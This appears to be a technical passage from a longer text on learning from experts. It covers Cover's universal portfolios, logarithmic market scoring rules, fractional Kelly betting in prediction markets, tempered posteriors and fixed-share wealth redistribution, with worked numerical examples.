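The experts can also be investors. Cover (1996), in *Universal Portfolios*, considers investors who each divide their wealth among m stocks in fixed fractions f = (f_1, …, f_m), which add up to 1, and trade at the end of each period to restore those fractions. If stock j's price is multiplied by x_j during a period, the investor's wealth is multiplied by Σ f_j x_j. Let S_T(f) be the product of these factors over T periods.

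Keeping fixed proportions of wealth in several stocks can earn much more than holding any single stock. *Universal Portfolios With and Without Transaction Costs*, by Blum and Kalai, repeats an earlier example in which one stock never changes price and the other alternately halves and doubles. Neither stock gains value over two periods. But if an investor rebalances every period to keep half their wealth in each, their wealth is multiplied by 3/4 and then by 3/2, a gain of 12.5 per cent every two periods. After 20 periods, a starting wealth of 1 grows to about 3.25.

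Nobody knows in advance which proportions will turn out best. Cover's solution is to imagine a continuum of portfolio managers, one for every possible f, who all start with the same tiny amount of money. Each manager keeps to their own proportions, and no money passes between them. Their pooled wealth is the average of S_T(f) over all f. A single investor can reproduce the pool on paper by holding, in the next period, the proportions

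f̂ = ∫ f S_T(f) df / ∫ S_T(f) df.

This is the average of all the managers' portfolios, weighted by their wealth, and Cover calls it the universal portfolio. In *Universal portfolios in continuous time*, Han and Schied (2025) prove that the pooled wealth is still the average of all the managers' wealth when trading is continuous.

The pool is a Bayesian mixture. Each manager is a hypothesis with a uniform prior, the growth factor Σ f_j x_j is the likelihood, and the manager's share of the pooled wealth is the posterior weight. Wong (2015) makes this comparison explicitly in *Universal portfolios in stochastic portfolio theory*, treating the logarithm of wealth as a log likelihood. He shows that, under suitable conditions, wealth concentrates exponentially fast around the strategy with the highest growth rate.

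In the two-stock example, the universal portfolio starts with half its wealth in each stock. When the volatile stock halves, managers who held a lot of it lose the most wealth, and the portfolio's share in that stock falls to 0.444. When the stock doubles, the share returns to 0.5. After 20 periods the portfolio has 2.34 times its starting wealth, or 72 per cent of the best manager's wealth. After 200 periods it has only about 26 per cent of the best manager's wealth, but by then that manager has multiplied their money by about 130,000.

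Kelly betting is a special case in which each "stock" is a contract on one outcome, and all but one of the contracts become worthless. A manager with fixed proportions f is then a full Kelly trader who always believes f. After 10 occurrences in 15 events, the pool stakes 11/17 of its wealth on the next occurrence, which is also the mean of the Beta curve in the simulation of a hundred traders. Cover and Ordentlich (1996), in *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, prove that this betting market is the hardest one for the universal portfolio, so real stocks, which rarely become worthless suddenly, are easier.

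The usual bound on regret is useless here, because each manager in a continuum starts with a zero share and ln(1/w_i) is infinite. Blum and Kalai get round this by looking at the best manager's neighbours. If a manager's portfolio consists of a fraction 1 − α of the best portfolio and a fraction α of anything else, it grows at least 1 − α times as fast in every period. Portfolios of this kind make up a fraction α^(m−1) of the whole range. With α = 1/(T + 1), each of them ends with more than 1/e of the best manager's wealth. A more careful version of the calculation removes the factor of 1/e and gives

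pooled wealth ≥ S_T(f*)/(T + 1)^(m−1),

where f* is the best portfolio in hindsight. The pool's logarithm of wealth therefore falls behind by at most (m − 1) ln(T + 1). With two assets, the bound is exact when one of them becomes worthless in every period, since the average of f^T between 0 and 1 is 1/(T + 1).

Cover and Ordentlich improve the bound by using a Dirichlet(1/2, …, 1/2) prior, which places more managers near the extremes at the start. The shortfall in log wealth is then at most ((m − 1)/2) ln(T + 1) + ln 2, so each additional stock adds about half as much to the bound as before. This version is now used outside finance. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) uses its guarantee for three assets, a fraction 1/(2T + 1) of the best wealth, in a method for detecting changes in a stream of data. For two assets, *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*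 (2025) gives a factor of √(π(T + 1)), and *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses the same factor to set error ranges around forecasts.

The universal portfolio's growth rate approaches that of the best fixed proportions, but the guarantee is weak over a human lifetime. After 22 years, or roughly 5,500 trading days, the bound allows a two-stock investor with the uniform prior to have only 1/5,500 of the best manager's wealth. With the Dirichlet prior, the fraction is still only about 1/130. Actual results have been far better. Blum and Kalai report that in every published experiment they cite on pairs of stocks, the best manager ended with less than twice the universal portfolio's wealth.

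Trading costs are a more serious practical problem because keeping proportions fixed requires constant trading. Blum and Kalai prove that a commission of c per trade only changes T to (1 + c)T in the bound. But the best manager pays the commission too, which lowers the target. When they charged 2 per cent on every purchase and sale in their tests, the spectacular gains did not appear, and rebalancing less often helped considerably.

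### A market maker with weights on outcomes

The markets described so far need enough traders on both sides for purchases to equal sales. In a market with few participants, someone who wants to trade may find nobody to trade with. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposed market scoring rules to address this problem. Under these rules, an automated market maker always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade.

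The logarithmic version works as follows. There are n possible outcomes with a contract on each, and z_k is the number of contracts on outcome k that the market maker has sold so far. The cost function is

C(z) = b ln Σ_k exp(z_k/b),

where b is a positive constant. A trader pays whatever amount their purchase adds to C. The price of a very small purchase is the derivative of C, which is

q_k = exp(z_k/b)/Σ_j exp(z_j/b).

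The prices are always positive and add up to 1, so nobody can make a guaranteed profit by buying or selling a complete set of contracts. With a larger b, a trade of a given size moves the price less.

With two outcomes and b = 100, the price starts at 0.50. A trader who buys 50 contracts pays 28.09, and the price rises to 0.622. If the outcome occurs, the trader collects 50 and makes a profit of 21.91, which equals 100 × ln(0.622/0.5). In general, a trader who moves the price of the winning outcome from q to q′ gains b ln(q′/q), which is b times the reduction in the price's log loss. A trader who can afford the purchase therefore maximises expected profit from a single visit by moving the price to their own probability.

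When several people trade, each trader's gain is measured from the price where the previous trader stopped, so the intermediate prices cancel and the market maker pays b ln(q_final/q_start) in total. Since the starting price is 1/n and the final price is at most 1, the loss is at most b ln n, which is 69.3 in the example. The market's sponsor pays in proportion to the improvement in the forecast.

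*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) gives another reason to prefer the logarithm. Suppose someone bets on whether a candidate will win if turnout is high. Under the logarithmic rule, the bet does not change the probability of high turnout, and no other scoring rule has this property.

The price formula is the same as the formula for Hedge's weights, with −ηL_i in place of z_k/b. Chen and Vaughan prove this correspondence using an imaginary market in which each expert is an outcome. Whenever expert i has a loss ℓ_i, someone sells εℓ_i contracts on that outcome to the market maker, where ε is a small constant. The prices are then exactly Hedge's weights with learning rate η = ε/b.

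The limit on the market maker's loss implies a limit on regret. In each round, the market maker pays about ε Σ w_i ℓ_i for contracts, which is ε times the learner's loss, with an error of at most ε²/b because the price moves during the trade. In total, it pays at most b ln n more than the contracts turn out to be worth. Summing over rounds and dividing by ε gives a regret of at most (ln n)/η + ηT. The best learning rate makes this 2√(T ln n), or 96 for ten experts and 1,000 rounds. This is looser than the bound of 34 above but grows at the same rate. Chen and Vaughan extend the result to any cost function for which the market maker's loss is bounded and prices change smoothly. Choosing a market's cost function is equivalent to choosing the penalty that keeps a learning algorithm from changing its weights too quickly.

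The logarithmic market maker is a different learner from the Kelly market because it puts weights on outcomes and updates them after each trade, while the Kelly market puts weights on traders and updates them after each result. Buying r contracts on an outcome multiplies its odds by exp(r/b), as Bayes' rule would after evidence with that likelihood ratio. In the example, buying 50 contracts has the same effect as evidence that is 1.65 times as likely if the outcome will occur as if it will not, regardless of who buys them.

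After each event, the Kelly market carries the updated wealth shares into the next one. The logarithmic market maker resets its prices to 1/n and keeps no record of who was right. A trader who buys 50 contracts on the losing side in ten consecutive markets moves the price to 0.622 every time, as long as they can pay 28.09 for each purchase. Chen and Vaughan's regret bound doesn't protect against this, because the "losses" in it are trades, not forecasting errors. Bad traders lose influence in this market only if they run out of money.

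In *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets*, Kutty and Sami (2011) combine the two kinds of weight in an algorithm that simulates a market scoring rule and keeps a budget for each source of data. A source gains or loses budget according to how much its report improved the forecast, and its budget limits how far it can move the next forecast. An attacker controls some of the sources and can see earlier reports and submit false ones at any time. No budget can fall below zero, which limits the damage the attacker can do. The budgets of honest sources grow exponentially in expectation, as a Kelly bettor's wealth does, so starting them with little influence does no lasting harm.

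### Prices as steps downhill

Full Kelly traders can also trade one at a time with an automated market maker. Frongillo, Della Penna and Reid analyse this case in *Interpreting prediction markets*, drawing each trader's belief and wealth at random from fixed distributions. They find that the price follows stochastic mirror descent, an optimisation method.

An ordinary descent method searches for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly taking a small step downhill. Mirror descent does the same but measures step length with a divergence suited to the problem, such as KL divergence for probabilities. It is stochastic if each step uses the slope at a single random sample. Hedge's update is a mirror descent step on the experts' weights, while in Frongillo and colleagues' market the steps update the price.

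At a price of q, a Kelly trader with wealth W and belief p buys W(p − q)/(q(1 − q)) contracts. The derivative of D(p‖q) with respect to q is −(p − q)/(q(1 − q)), so the purchase is −W times this derivative. Each trade therefore pushes the price in the direction that reduces its divergence from that trader's belief. On average, the price moves towards the wealth-weighted mean belief, which minimises the wealth-weighted divergence from all the beliefs and is also the price at which an auctioneer would clear the market.

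A single trade can still move the price a long way, and b controls how far. Suppose the price is 0.50 and a trader with wealth 1 and a belief of 0.8 buys 1.2 contracts. The price moves to 0.53 if b is 10 and to 0.77 if b is 1. The next trader may push it back just as far. Convergence results for mirror descent apply to the average of all the steps, and the last step may be a poor estimate. Frongillo and colleagues therefore recommend averaging a market's prices over time to find the traders' mean belief.

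They tested this on a survey of people's probabilities for a US election result in each of the 50 states. For every state, they drew traders at random from the survey answers and simulated 100 trades, with 20 runs at each of nine values of b from 1 to 50. In a state where opinions were spread out around a mean of 0.26, with b at 1, the average price was much closer to the mean than the last price was. With b at 10, the last price was closer early on, because the average still included prices from before the market had moved away from its starting point. Averaging helped much less in a state where most people agreed on a probability near 0.9. The theory also suggests that increasing b in proportion to the square root of the number of trades would make the price settle down.

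Frongillo and colleagues acknowledge that their Kelly traders choose how much to buy as if the price were fixed, although a logarithmic market maker raises the price during the purchase. The exact correspondence with mirror descent therefore holds for a market maker that changes its price only after each trade.

A larger limitation is that no results arrive while the price is moving, so wealth never passes from bad forecasters to good ones. The price converges on the traders' average belief, whether or not it is right. In another of the paper's simulations, each trader sees six tosses of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time and combines them with a mild prior belief that the coin is fair. The average belief is 0.586, and more trading only brings the average price closer to that number.

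## Traders who stake a fraction of the Kelly amount

Many bettors who use the Kelly formula stake only half or a quarter of the full amount, because wealth swings so much at the full stake. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, work through the trade-off for an even-money bet that wins three times in four, like the bets in Kelly's example of the private wire. At the full Kelly stake of half of wealth, the logarithm of wealth grows by an average of 0.131 a bet, with a variance of 0.226. Halving the stake cuts the growth by about a quarter, to 0.095, and the variance by more than three quarters, to 0.049.

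A smaller stake also protects against mistaken beliefs. A bettor who estimates the chances from limited data will sometimes overestimate their advantage and bet too much, which is more dangerous than betting too little.

### A full Kelly bet on a blended belief

A fractional Kelly trader stakes λ times the Kelly amount, where λ is a fixed number below 1. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is the same as a full Kelly bet on a different belief:

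λ(p − q)/(1 − q) = (p′ − q)/(1 − q), where p′ = λp + (1 − λ)q.

The blended belief p′ lies between the trader's own probability and the price. If the price is 0.40, a trader who assigns the event a probability of 0.60 and stakes half the Kelly amount bets exactly as much as a full Kelly trader who assigns it 0.50.

λ can also be read as the trader's confidence in their own opinion relative to the market's. Suppose a trader bases their probability on t past trials of the event and thinks the price reflects t′ other trials. Under a standard type of prior, the trader's updated probability by Bayes' rule is p′ with λ = t/(t + t′). With 10 trials of their own and 30 behind the price, λ is 0.25. This calculation assumes the two sets of trials are separate, so if the price already reflects some of the trader's own evidence, the blend counts that evidence twice.

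Now suppose everyone in the market uses the same λ. The price is the wealth-weighted average of the blended beliefs, so q = λ Σ w_i p_i + (1 − λ)q, which simplifies to q = Σ w_i p_i. The price formula is therefore the same as for full Kelly traders, but wealth moves more slowly. If the event occurs, trader i's wealth is multiplied by p′_i/q, and the new share is

(1 − λ)w_i + λ w_i p_i/q.

A trader's new wealth share is a weighted average of the old share and the Bayesian posterior weight. In effect, each trader sets aside a fraction 1 − λ of their wealth, bets the rest as a full Kelly trader would, then pools the two amounts and divides them again for the next event.

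The drawer limits the damage from any single mistake. A full Kelly trader who gives probability zero to something that happens loses everything, while a fractional Kelly trader loses only a fraction λ of their wealth. The cost is a weaker guarantee for the price. The bound for full Kelly traders still holds for the blended beliefs, so the market's total log loss L exceeds that of p′_i by at most ln(1/w_i). Because the logarithm is concave, the loss of p′_i is at most λL_i + (1 − λ)L, where L_i is the loss of the trader's own probabilities. Combining the two gives

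L ≤ L_i + (1/λ) ln(1/w_i).

With a hundred equally wealthy traders and λ = 0.2, the price's loss can exceed the best trader's by up to 23, compared with 4.6 under full Kelly betting.

If the traders use different fractions, a trader with wealth w_i who stakes λ_i of the Kelly amount buys as many contracts as a full Kelly trader with wealth λ_i w_i. The price is therefore

q = Σ λ_i w_i p_i / Σ λ_i w_i.

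A trader's confidence, expressed as the fraction of the Kelly amount they stake, affects the price as much as their wealth does. Suppose A, B and C have equal wealth and assign an event probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, but use fractions of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The price is 0.629, whereas it would be 0.50 if they all used the same fraction. It is higher because A uses the largest fraction, whether or not A has good reason to be so confident.

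### Fractional betting is not quite tempering

Statisticians can make Bayes' rule more cautious by using a tempered posterior, which applies Hedge's update under log loss, p^η, with η below 1. With η = 0.5, for example, two observations count as one. A market of fractional Kelly traders has an update close to that of a tempered posterior with η = λ, but not identical to it.

A third rule is useful for comparison. Traders with constant relative risk aversion, also called isoelastic traders, bet the same fraction of their wealth whether they are rich or poor. They maximise the expected value of W^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where W is wealth after the bet and γ measures their aversion to risk. A full Kelly trader has γ = 1. With γ = 1/η and bets that last for one event, the best choice is to make wealth in each outcome proportional to (p_ik/q_k)^η. The trader must be able to afford this, so the amounts have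 to be divided by

K_i = Σ q_k (p_ik/q_k)^η,

which differs from trader to trader.

Suppose A, B and C start with equal wealth and the event occurs once. With r = p_i/q, the three rules give them the following shares. Under full Kelly betting, A's share would be 0.533.

| | Wealth is multiplied by | A (0.8) | B (0.5) | C (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional Kelly, λ = 0.5 | 1 − λ + λr | 0.433 | 0.333 | 0.233 |
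| Tempering, η = 0.5 | r^η, divided by one total for everyone | 0.437 | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Relative risk aversion of 2 | r^η, divided by the trader's own K_i | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 |

If a trader's belief is near the price, r = 1 + ε with ε small, and all three multipliers equal 1 + λε up to terms of order ε². Fractional Kelly therefore approximates tempering well for a single event when traders nearly agree.

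If the event occurs once and fails to occur once, a tempered posterior gives A a weight of 0.308 in either order, because it multiplies the likelihoods together. Under fractional Kelly betting, later results count for more, so A ends with a weight of 0.329 if the occurrence came last and 0.315 if it came first.

The neglected terms also favour traders who disagree with the price. For any r other than 1, the multiplier 1 − λ + λr is larger than r^λ, and the gap grows as r moves away from 1. Dividing by K_i has a similar effect, since K_i is 1 for a trader who agrees with the price and less than 1 for everyone else. Tempering does not favour dissenting traders in this way, and over thousands of events this difference decides whether a minority opinion survives.

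### A market that tempers exactly

The tempered posterior is exact in one market, but there it describes traders' shares of consumption. *Price Probabilities* (Massari, 2020) uses the type of economy that Blume and Easley study, in which traders plan their spending over an unlimited future. All traders have the same patience β and relative risk aversion γ, total consumption is constant, and there is a contract for every state of the world.

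Suppose trader i consumes c_i today and will consume c′_i tomorrow if outcome k occurs. A contract that pays 1 in that case costs q_k today. At the best plan, the trader cannot gain by giving up a little consumption now to buy slightly more of the contract, so the marginal cost equals the expected marginal benefit:

q_k c_i^(−γ) = β p_ik (c′_i)^(−γ).

Rearranging gives c′_i = c_i (β p_ik/q_k)^(1/γ). Both β and q_k are the same for every trader, so they cancel from consumption shares. Trader i's share is therefore multiplied by p_ik^(1/γ) and divided by a common total, which is the tempered update with η = 1/γ.

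The trader-specific constant has disappeared because traders with a long horizon can balance their budgets by consuming more or less today. A one-period bettor doesn't have that option and must spend exactly their current wealth on contracts for the next event.

Massari rescales this market's contract prices to add up to 1 and takes them as its forecasts. These forecasts are proportional to (Σ c_i p_ik^η)^(1/η), where c_i is now the share of consumption before the event. The market's weights are a tempered posterior, but its forecast is not the average of the traders' beliefs under those weights. With three or more outcomes, it may not be an average of their beliefs under any weights.

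### Prices with a short memory

Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation of 100 traders with λ = 0.2. This time the price kept moving up and down long after the overall frequency of the event had settled near 0.5. The price closely matched a discounted frequency, in which each result counts for 0.96 times as much as the one after it. The researchers tuned the 0.96 by hand.

The share formula shows where such a factor comes from. Let V = Σ w_i(p_i − q)² be the wealth-weighted variance of the traders' beliefs, and let x be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Putting the new shares into the price formula gives a new price of

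q + κ(x − q), where κ = λV/(q(1 − q)).

Each result moves the price a fraction κ of the way towards 1 or 0. If κ were constant, the price would be exactly a discounted frequency with a factor of 1 − κ. A factor of 0.96 at a price of 0.5 corresponds to V = 0.05. Beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.083, so 0.05 is plausible for a market in which wealth has begun to concentrate. As wealth concentrates further, V should fall and the best-fitting factor should rise.

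With full Kelly traders and evenly spread beliefs, κ falls with V to about 1/(n + 3) after n events, so all past results have equal weight. At λ = 0.2, a result's influence halves after about 17 events. If κ stayed at 0.04, the price would fluctuate around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, no matter how long the market ran.

The simulation is also evidence against the tempering claim. After 150 events, 69 of which had occurred, wealth was spread much more evenly than the ordinary posterior. A tempered posterior with η = 0.2 would be the Beta distribution after 30 trials instead of 150. But Beygelzimer and colleagues found that no Beta distribution based on fewer trials fitted the wealth precisely.

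### When minorities survive

The same formula explains how fractional betting can make a market more accurate than any of its traders. If the true probability is p*, the expected change in price is κ(p* − q), which is always towards p*. When the price is too high, traders with low beliefs gain on average, and their gains bring it down. This also happens with full Kelly traders, but eventually one of them takes all the wealth, V falls to zero and the price stops moving. Smaller stakes can prevent this by keeping traders with different beliefs in the market.

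Kets, Pennock and colleagues, in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, simulated two traders with fixed beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8 betting on an event with a true probability of 0.6. They ran each market for 100,000 events, averaged the last 10,000 and repeated this 1,000 times for every value of λ, the fraction of the Kelly amount staked. With full Kelly betting, the trader who believed 0.8 ended up with all the wealth and the price went to 0.8. At λ = 0.01 both traders survived, with about 40 and 60 per cent of the wealth respectively, and the average price was 0.6. Adding a third trader who believed 0.5 did not change the price at λ = 0.01. As λ rose, the trader who believed 0.3 was the first to lose their wealth, and the price moved towards 0.5, the most accurate of the three beliefs. Traders with constant relative risk aversion behaved in much the same way when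 their risk aversion, γ, rose from 1 to 20.

However, Kets and colleagues prove that if both traders err in the same direction, the one closer to the truth takes all the wealth, even with smaller stakes.

Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, found that two fractional Kelly traders both survive exactly when each would recover from near ruin. If the trader who believes 0.8 owns nearly everything, the price is close to 0.8 and the other trader's blended belief is about 0.8 − 0.5λ. If this blended belief has a smaller KL divergence from the truth than 0.8 has, the poorer trader's wealth grows faster and that trader recovers. In the example from Kets and colleagues, this holds for any λ below about 0.85. When both traders survive, the price never settles and repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to each trader's belief.

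Bottazzi and Giachini disagree with Kets and colleagues about the average price. They repeated the experiment at λ = 0.01, with a million independent runs for each of nine true probabilities, and for many of these the average price differed from the true probability by a small but statistically significant amount. They attribute the earlier result to error bars that were too wide because each price in a run depends heavily on the one before. The formula for κ gives a reason to expect a bias. In the long run, upward and downward moves cancel, so κ(p* − q) averages to zero. The true probability therefore equals the average of the prices weighted by κ, which need not be the plain average.

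The bias disappears as λ goes to zero, as Kets and colleagues had conjectured. Bottazzi and Giachini derive this limit from an approximation that treats wealth as changing continuously. They doubt its practical importance, because at λ = 0.01 a trader behaves like someone with a relative risk aversion between 75 and 120. In an experiment by Holt and Laury, at most 6 per cent of people had a relative risk aversion above 1.37. At the more realistic fractions of a half and a quarter, the bias is much larger. Their criticism is strong if people bet small amounts because they fear losses, but weaker if they do so because they trust the price, since that requires no unusual attitude to risk.

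Whether the average price beats the best trader depends partly on the measure of error. In one of Bottazzi and Giachini's examples, the truth is 0.2, the traders' beliefs are 0.1 and 0.32, λ is 0.96, and the average price is 0.319. The belief of 0.1 is closest to the truth in absolute distance. But the belief of 0.32 has a smaller KL divergence from the truth, and the average price has a slightly smaller one still. *Far from the madding crowd* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2019), the published version of this work, concludes that when more than one trader survives, the average price always loses less information than any individual belief.

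That result is about an average over time, which smooths out the price's fluctuations, whereas someone who consults the market on a given day sees only that day's price. Dindo and Massari (2020), in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, use a stricter test, the average KL divergence of the prices themselves. For traders with logarithmic utility, whose blended beliefs make them fractional Kelly traders, they prove that no trader's blended belief is more accurate than the price in the long run, and that every surviving trader's is as accurate as the price. They also prove that blending with the price never makes a trader less accurate than their own fixed belief. The price is therefore more accurate than the best fixed belief if the trader who holds that belief blends and at least one other opinion survives.

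In the main example, the truth is 0.5 and the two traders believe 0.4 and 0.7. Both survive if λ is below two thirds. At λ = 0.2, the continuous approximation gives an average price of about 0.49 and a standard deviation of about 0.045. The average KL divergence of the prices from the truth is then roughly 0.004, compared with 0.020 for the better trader. A tempered posterior with η = 0.2 favours 0.4 over 0.7 by a factor that grows about 1.3 per cent per event on average, so it eliminates 0.7 more slowly than an ordinary posterior would, but its forecast still ends at 0.4.

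Dindo and Massari call the market's accuracy a self-fulfilling prophecy. If traders whose beliefs lie on both sides of the truth rely almost entirely on the price, the price becomes almost exactly right, even though none of them knows the truth. But this reliance also makes errors in the price shrink more slowly. In the example with λ = 0.001, κ is about 0.00008 near the truth, so an error takes around 12,500 events to shrink by a factor of 2.7.

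The traders also need some opinion of their own. Bottazzi and Giachini consider a trader who abandons an initial belief and adopts the last market price instead. If this trader is too small to affect the market, the strategy makes money in all their calculations. In a market of two traders, however, it removes one of the two opinions. Each new price is an average of the last price and the other trader's belief, so the price moves steadily towards that belief, even if the imitator's initial belief was correct.

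### When every hypothesis is wrong

Tempering can improve on Bayes' rule when none of the hypotheses is true. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads one third or two thirds of the time. The best forecast is 0.5, which requires equal weights. Under Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two weights is 2 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 100 tosses that difference is typically around 10, so the ratio is about 1,000 to 1. The Bayesian is then nearly certain of one wrong hypothesis and may later become nearly certain of the other. With η = 0.5 the ratio is about 32 to 1, and with η = 0.1 it is 2 to 1.

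Massari works through the case in which heads and tails alternate. After each head, Bayes' rule assigns a probability of 0.556 to another head, but the next toss is a tail. The market with γ = 2, which weights past evidence by a half, assigns 0.529. Over each pair of tosses, this market's log loss is 1.447, compared with 1.504 for Bayes' rule and 1.386 for a constant forecast of 0.5. If every toss lands heads, the total losses of the market and Bayes' rule differ by at most a constant.

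More generally, Massari proves that when γ is above 1, the total loss exceeds that of Bayes' rule by at most a constant, and that it falls below that of Bayes' rule by an amount that grows without limit whenever the Bayesian posterior fails to settle on one hypothesis. Traders with γ below 1 overreact to evidence, and for them the results are reversed.

The improvement is real but limited to a few cases. With finitely many hypotheses and independent trials, the posterior usually fails to settle only if two hypotheses are exactly equally far from the truth in KL divergence. Otherwise, both methods converge quickly on the nearest hypothesis. Even for the fair coin, the gain per toss shrinks towards zero, because the weights eventually become lopsided under any fixed η too. The strictly alternating sequence is unusually favourable because it keeps returning the weights to equality.

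Massari compares his markets with the statistician Peter Grünwald's Safe Bayesian method, which also uses a learning rate of 1 or less to guard against wrong models. The choice of that rate is crucial to Grünwald's method. Massari cites work by Grünwald and van Ommen in which Bayesian averaging over a finite set of linear regression models forecasts less well than rules that underreact to evidence. He also cites a review by Timmermann, who found that combinations of forecasts often do better when their weights change more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribes. These cases suggest that slower updating is useful well beyond exact ties, probably because data are limited in real forecasting problems and the best model is not obvious for a long time.

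Recent theory mostly concerns the long-run behavior of cautious posteriors. Mildner (2026), in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces*, studies Gibbs posteriors, which weight hypotheses by their losses much as Hedge weights experts and include tempered posteriors as a special case. He proves that, under stated conditions, these posteriors concentrate on hypotheses whose long-run loss is close to the lowest attainable, and he shows how fast. The results allow for dependent data, wrong models and cases in which no single hypothesis is best. The learning rate may fall over time, provided that its product with the number of observations grows faster than the logarithm of that number. These theorems support tempering by showing that a tempered forecaster still learns. They do not show that a tempered forecast is better than a Bayesian one, and the concentration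 they establish removes minority opinions.

### Learning the fraction

A trader who does not know how far to trust their own judgement can learn λ from results. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest treating the choice of λ as a prediction problem with two experts, the trader and the market. Following the market means betting according to a belief of q, which is the same as not betting.

The trader starts by giving each expert half of their wealth. Let G be the factor by which full Kelly betting on the trader's own beliefs would have multiplied wealth so far. If the trader started with 1, they now have 1/2 + G/2, and the part that follows their own beliefs is a fraction

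λ = G/(1 + G)

of the total. This is the posterior weight on oneself. A trader who believes 0.60 at a price of 0.40 begins with λ = 0.5. If the event occurs, G is 1.5 and λ rises to 0.6. If it does not, G is 0.667 and λ falls to 0.4.

The trader puts half the money in a drawer at the start and never moves any between the drawer and the bets, whereas a trader with a fixed λ has to rebalance after every event. The trader who uses the drawer can never lose more than half of their starting wealth, and always has at least half of what full Kelly betting would have produced.

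If every trader sets aside half their wealth at the start and bets the full Kelly amount with the rest, the money set aside has no effect on the price. Each trader's share of the remaining money follows Bayes' rule exactly, and the price is the same as if nobody had held anything back. With beliefs of 0.4 and 0.7 and a true probability of 0.5, the trader who believes 0.7 keeps half of their original wealth, but their bets shrink toward zero and the price settles at 0.4. If both traders had instead always staked a fraction λ = 0.2 of the Kelly amount, the price would have stayed near 0.5.

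## Redistributing wealth to follow a changing best predictor

The guarantee for a full Kelly market compares its prices with the forecasts of a single trader over the whole series of events. If different traders are best at different times, even the best single trader may forecast poorly overall, so the market can satisfy the guarantee and still do badly.

Suppose traders A, B and C start with equal wealth and assign an event probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The event occurs in 80 of the first 100 rounds, and then conditions change so that it occurs in only one round in five. By then, A owns nearly everything and C's share is below one part in 10³⁶. C is now the best forecaster, but A's money goes to B first because B had much more left than C. B overtakes A about 30 rounds after the change. C does not catch up with B until about 332 rounds after the change, and for most of that time the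 price is close to 0.5.

Over those 332 events, the price's log loss exceeds C's by 82.5. An actual trader in C's position would have gone bankrupt long before, because even if the market held a trillion dollars, C would have less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a dollar. Fractional Kelly betting also discounts old results, but it sets no minimum for a losing trader's share.

### A levy on wealth

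Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this problem by adding one step to the usual update of experts' weights. Their method, fixed share, still keeps only one weight per expert. In a market, the extra step is a levy. After each event, every trader pays a fraction τ of their wealth into a fund, and the market divides the fund equally among all n traders. If trader i has a share w̃_i after the bets pay out, the levy changes it to

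(1 − τ)w̃_i + τ/n.

If A, B and C start with equal wealth and the event occurs once, their shares become 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133. A 10 per cent levy then changes the shares to 0.513, 0.333 and 0.153, so the next price is 0.608 instead of 0.62.

The effect is small after one event but large after a long run. If the event keeps occurring, the shares settle at the values in the first row below. The other rows show what happens when the event stops.

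| | A (0.8) | B (0.5) | C (0.2) | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a long run of occurrences | 0.873 | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.749 |
| The event does not occur | 0.658 | 0.183 | 0.159 | 0.650 |
| It fails to occur again | 0.371 | 0.268 | 0.360 | 0.503 |
| And a third time | 0.168 | 0.276 | 0.556 | 0.384 |

C owns more than half the wealth after three events. The disadvantage is that the price never rises above 0.749 during the run, although A has been right to say 0.8 or more throughout. As a result, the market's log loss is 0.066 per event higher than A's.

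Part of each payment comes straight back to the trader who made it. The fraction that really leaves is

α = τ(n − 1)/n,

or 0.067 for three traders and a levy of 10 per cent. Every trader starts each round with at least τ/n of the wealth, and keeps at least 1 − α of whatever they hold after the bets. Over any stretch of s events, the price's loss can therefore exceed trader i's by at most ln(n/τ) + (s − 1) ln(1/(1 − α)). For a stretch of 20 events this is 4.7, regardless of what happened before the stretch began. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) study guarantees of this kind, known as adaptive regret.

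### Bayes' rule over sequences of traders

Even with the levy, fixed share is exact Bayesian updating, but with a different set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a sequence that assigns one trader to every round, such as "A for the first 100 rounds, then C". Its forecast in each round is that of the trader assigned to that round.

The prior describes a random process that picks the first trader uniformly at random. Between rounds, the process stays with the current trader with probability 1 − α and moves to each of the other n − 1 traders with probability α/(n − 1).

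Let w_i be the total weight, before some round, of all the sequences that name trader i for that round. In the first round, w_i is 1/n. These sequences may have different histories, but they all give the event the same probability, p_i. The Bayesian's forecast is therefore q = Σ w_i p_i. If the event occurs, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each of these sequences by p_i/q, so their total becomes w̃_i = w_i p_i/q. If the event does not occur, the factor is (1 − p_i)/(1 − q).

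For the next round, a fraction 1 − α of that total belongs to sequences that stay with trader i. The fraction is the same for every history, because the chance of a switch depends only on the current trader. Sequences that move to trader i from elsewhere bring in α/(n − 1) times the weight of all the others. The new total is

(1 − α)w̃_i + α(1 − w̃_i)/(n − 1),

and substituting α = τ(n − 1)/n turns this into (1 − τ)w̃_i + τ/n. The market's shares and the Bayesian's totals start equal and follow the same rule, so they stay equal in every round.

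Three traders and ten rounds give 59,049 possible sequences of best forecasters, and the traders' three wealth shares are enough to track all of them. Each trader's share is now the probability that they are the right one to follow in the next round. The traders don't need to expect a change, because the levy rate alone represents the belief that the best forecaster changes with probability α. Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary full Kelly market.

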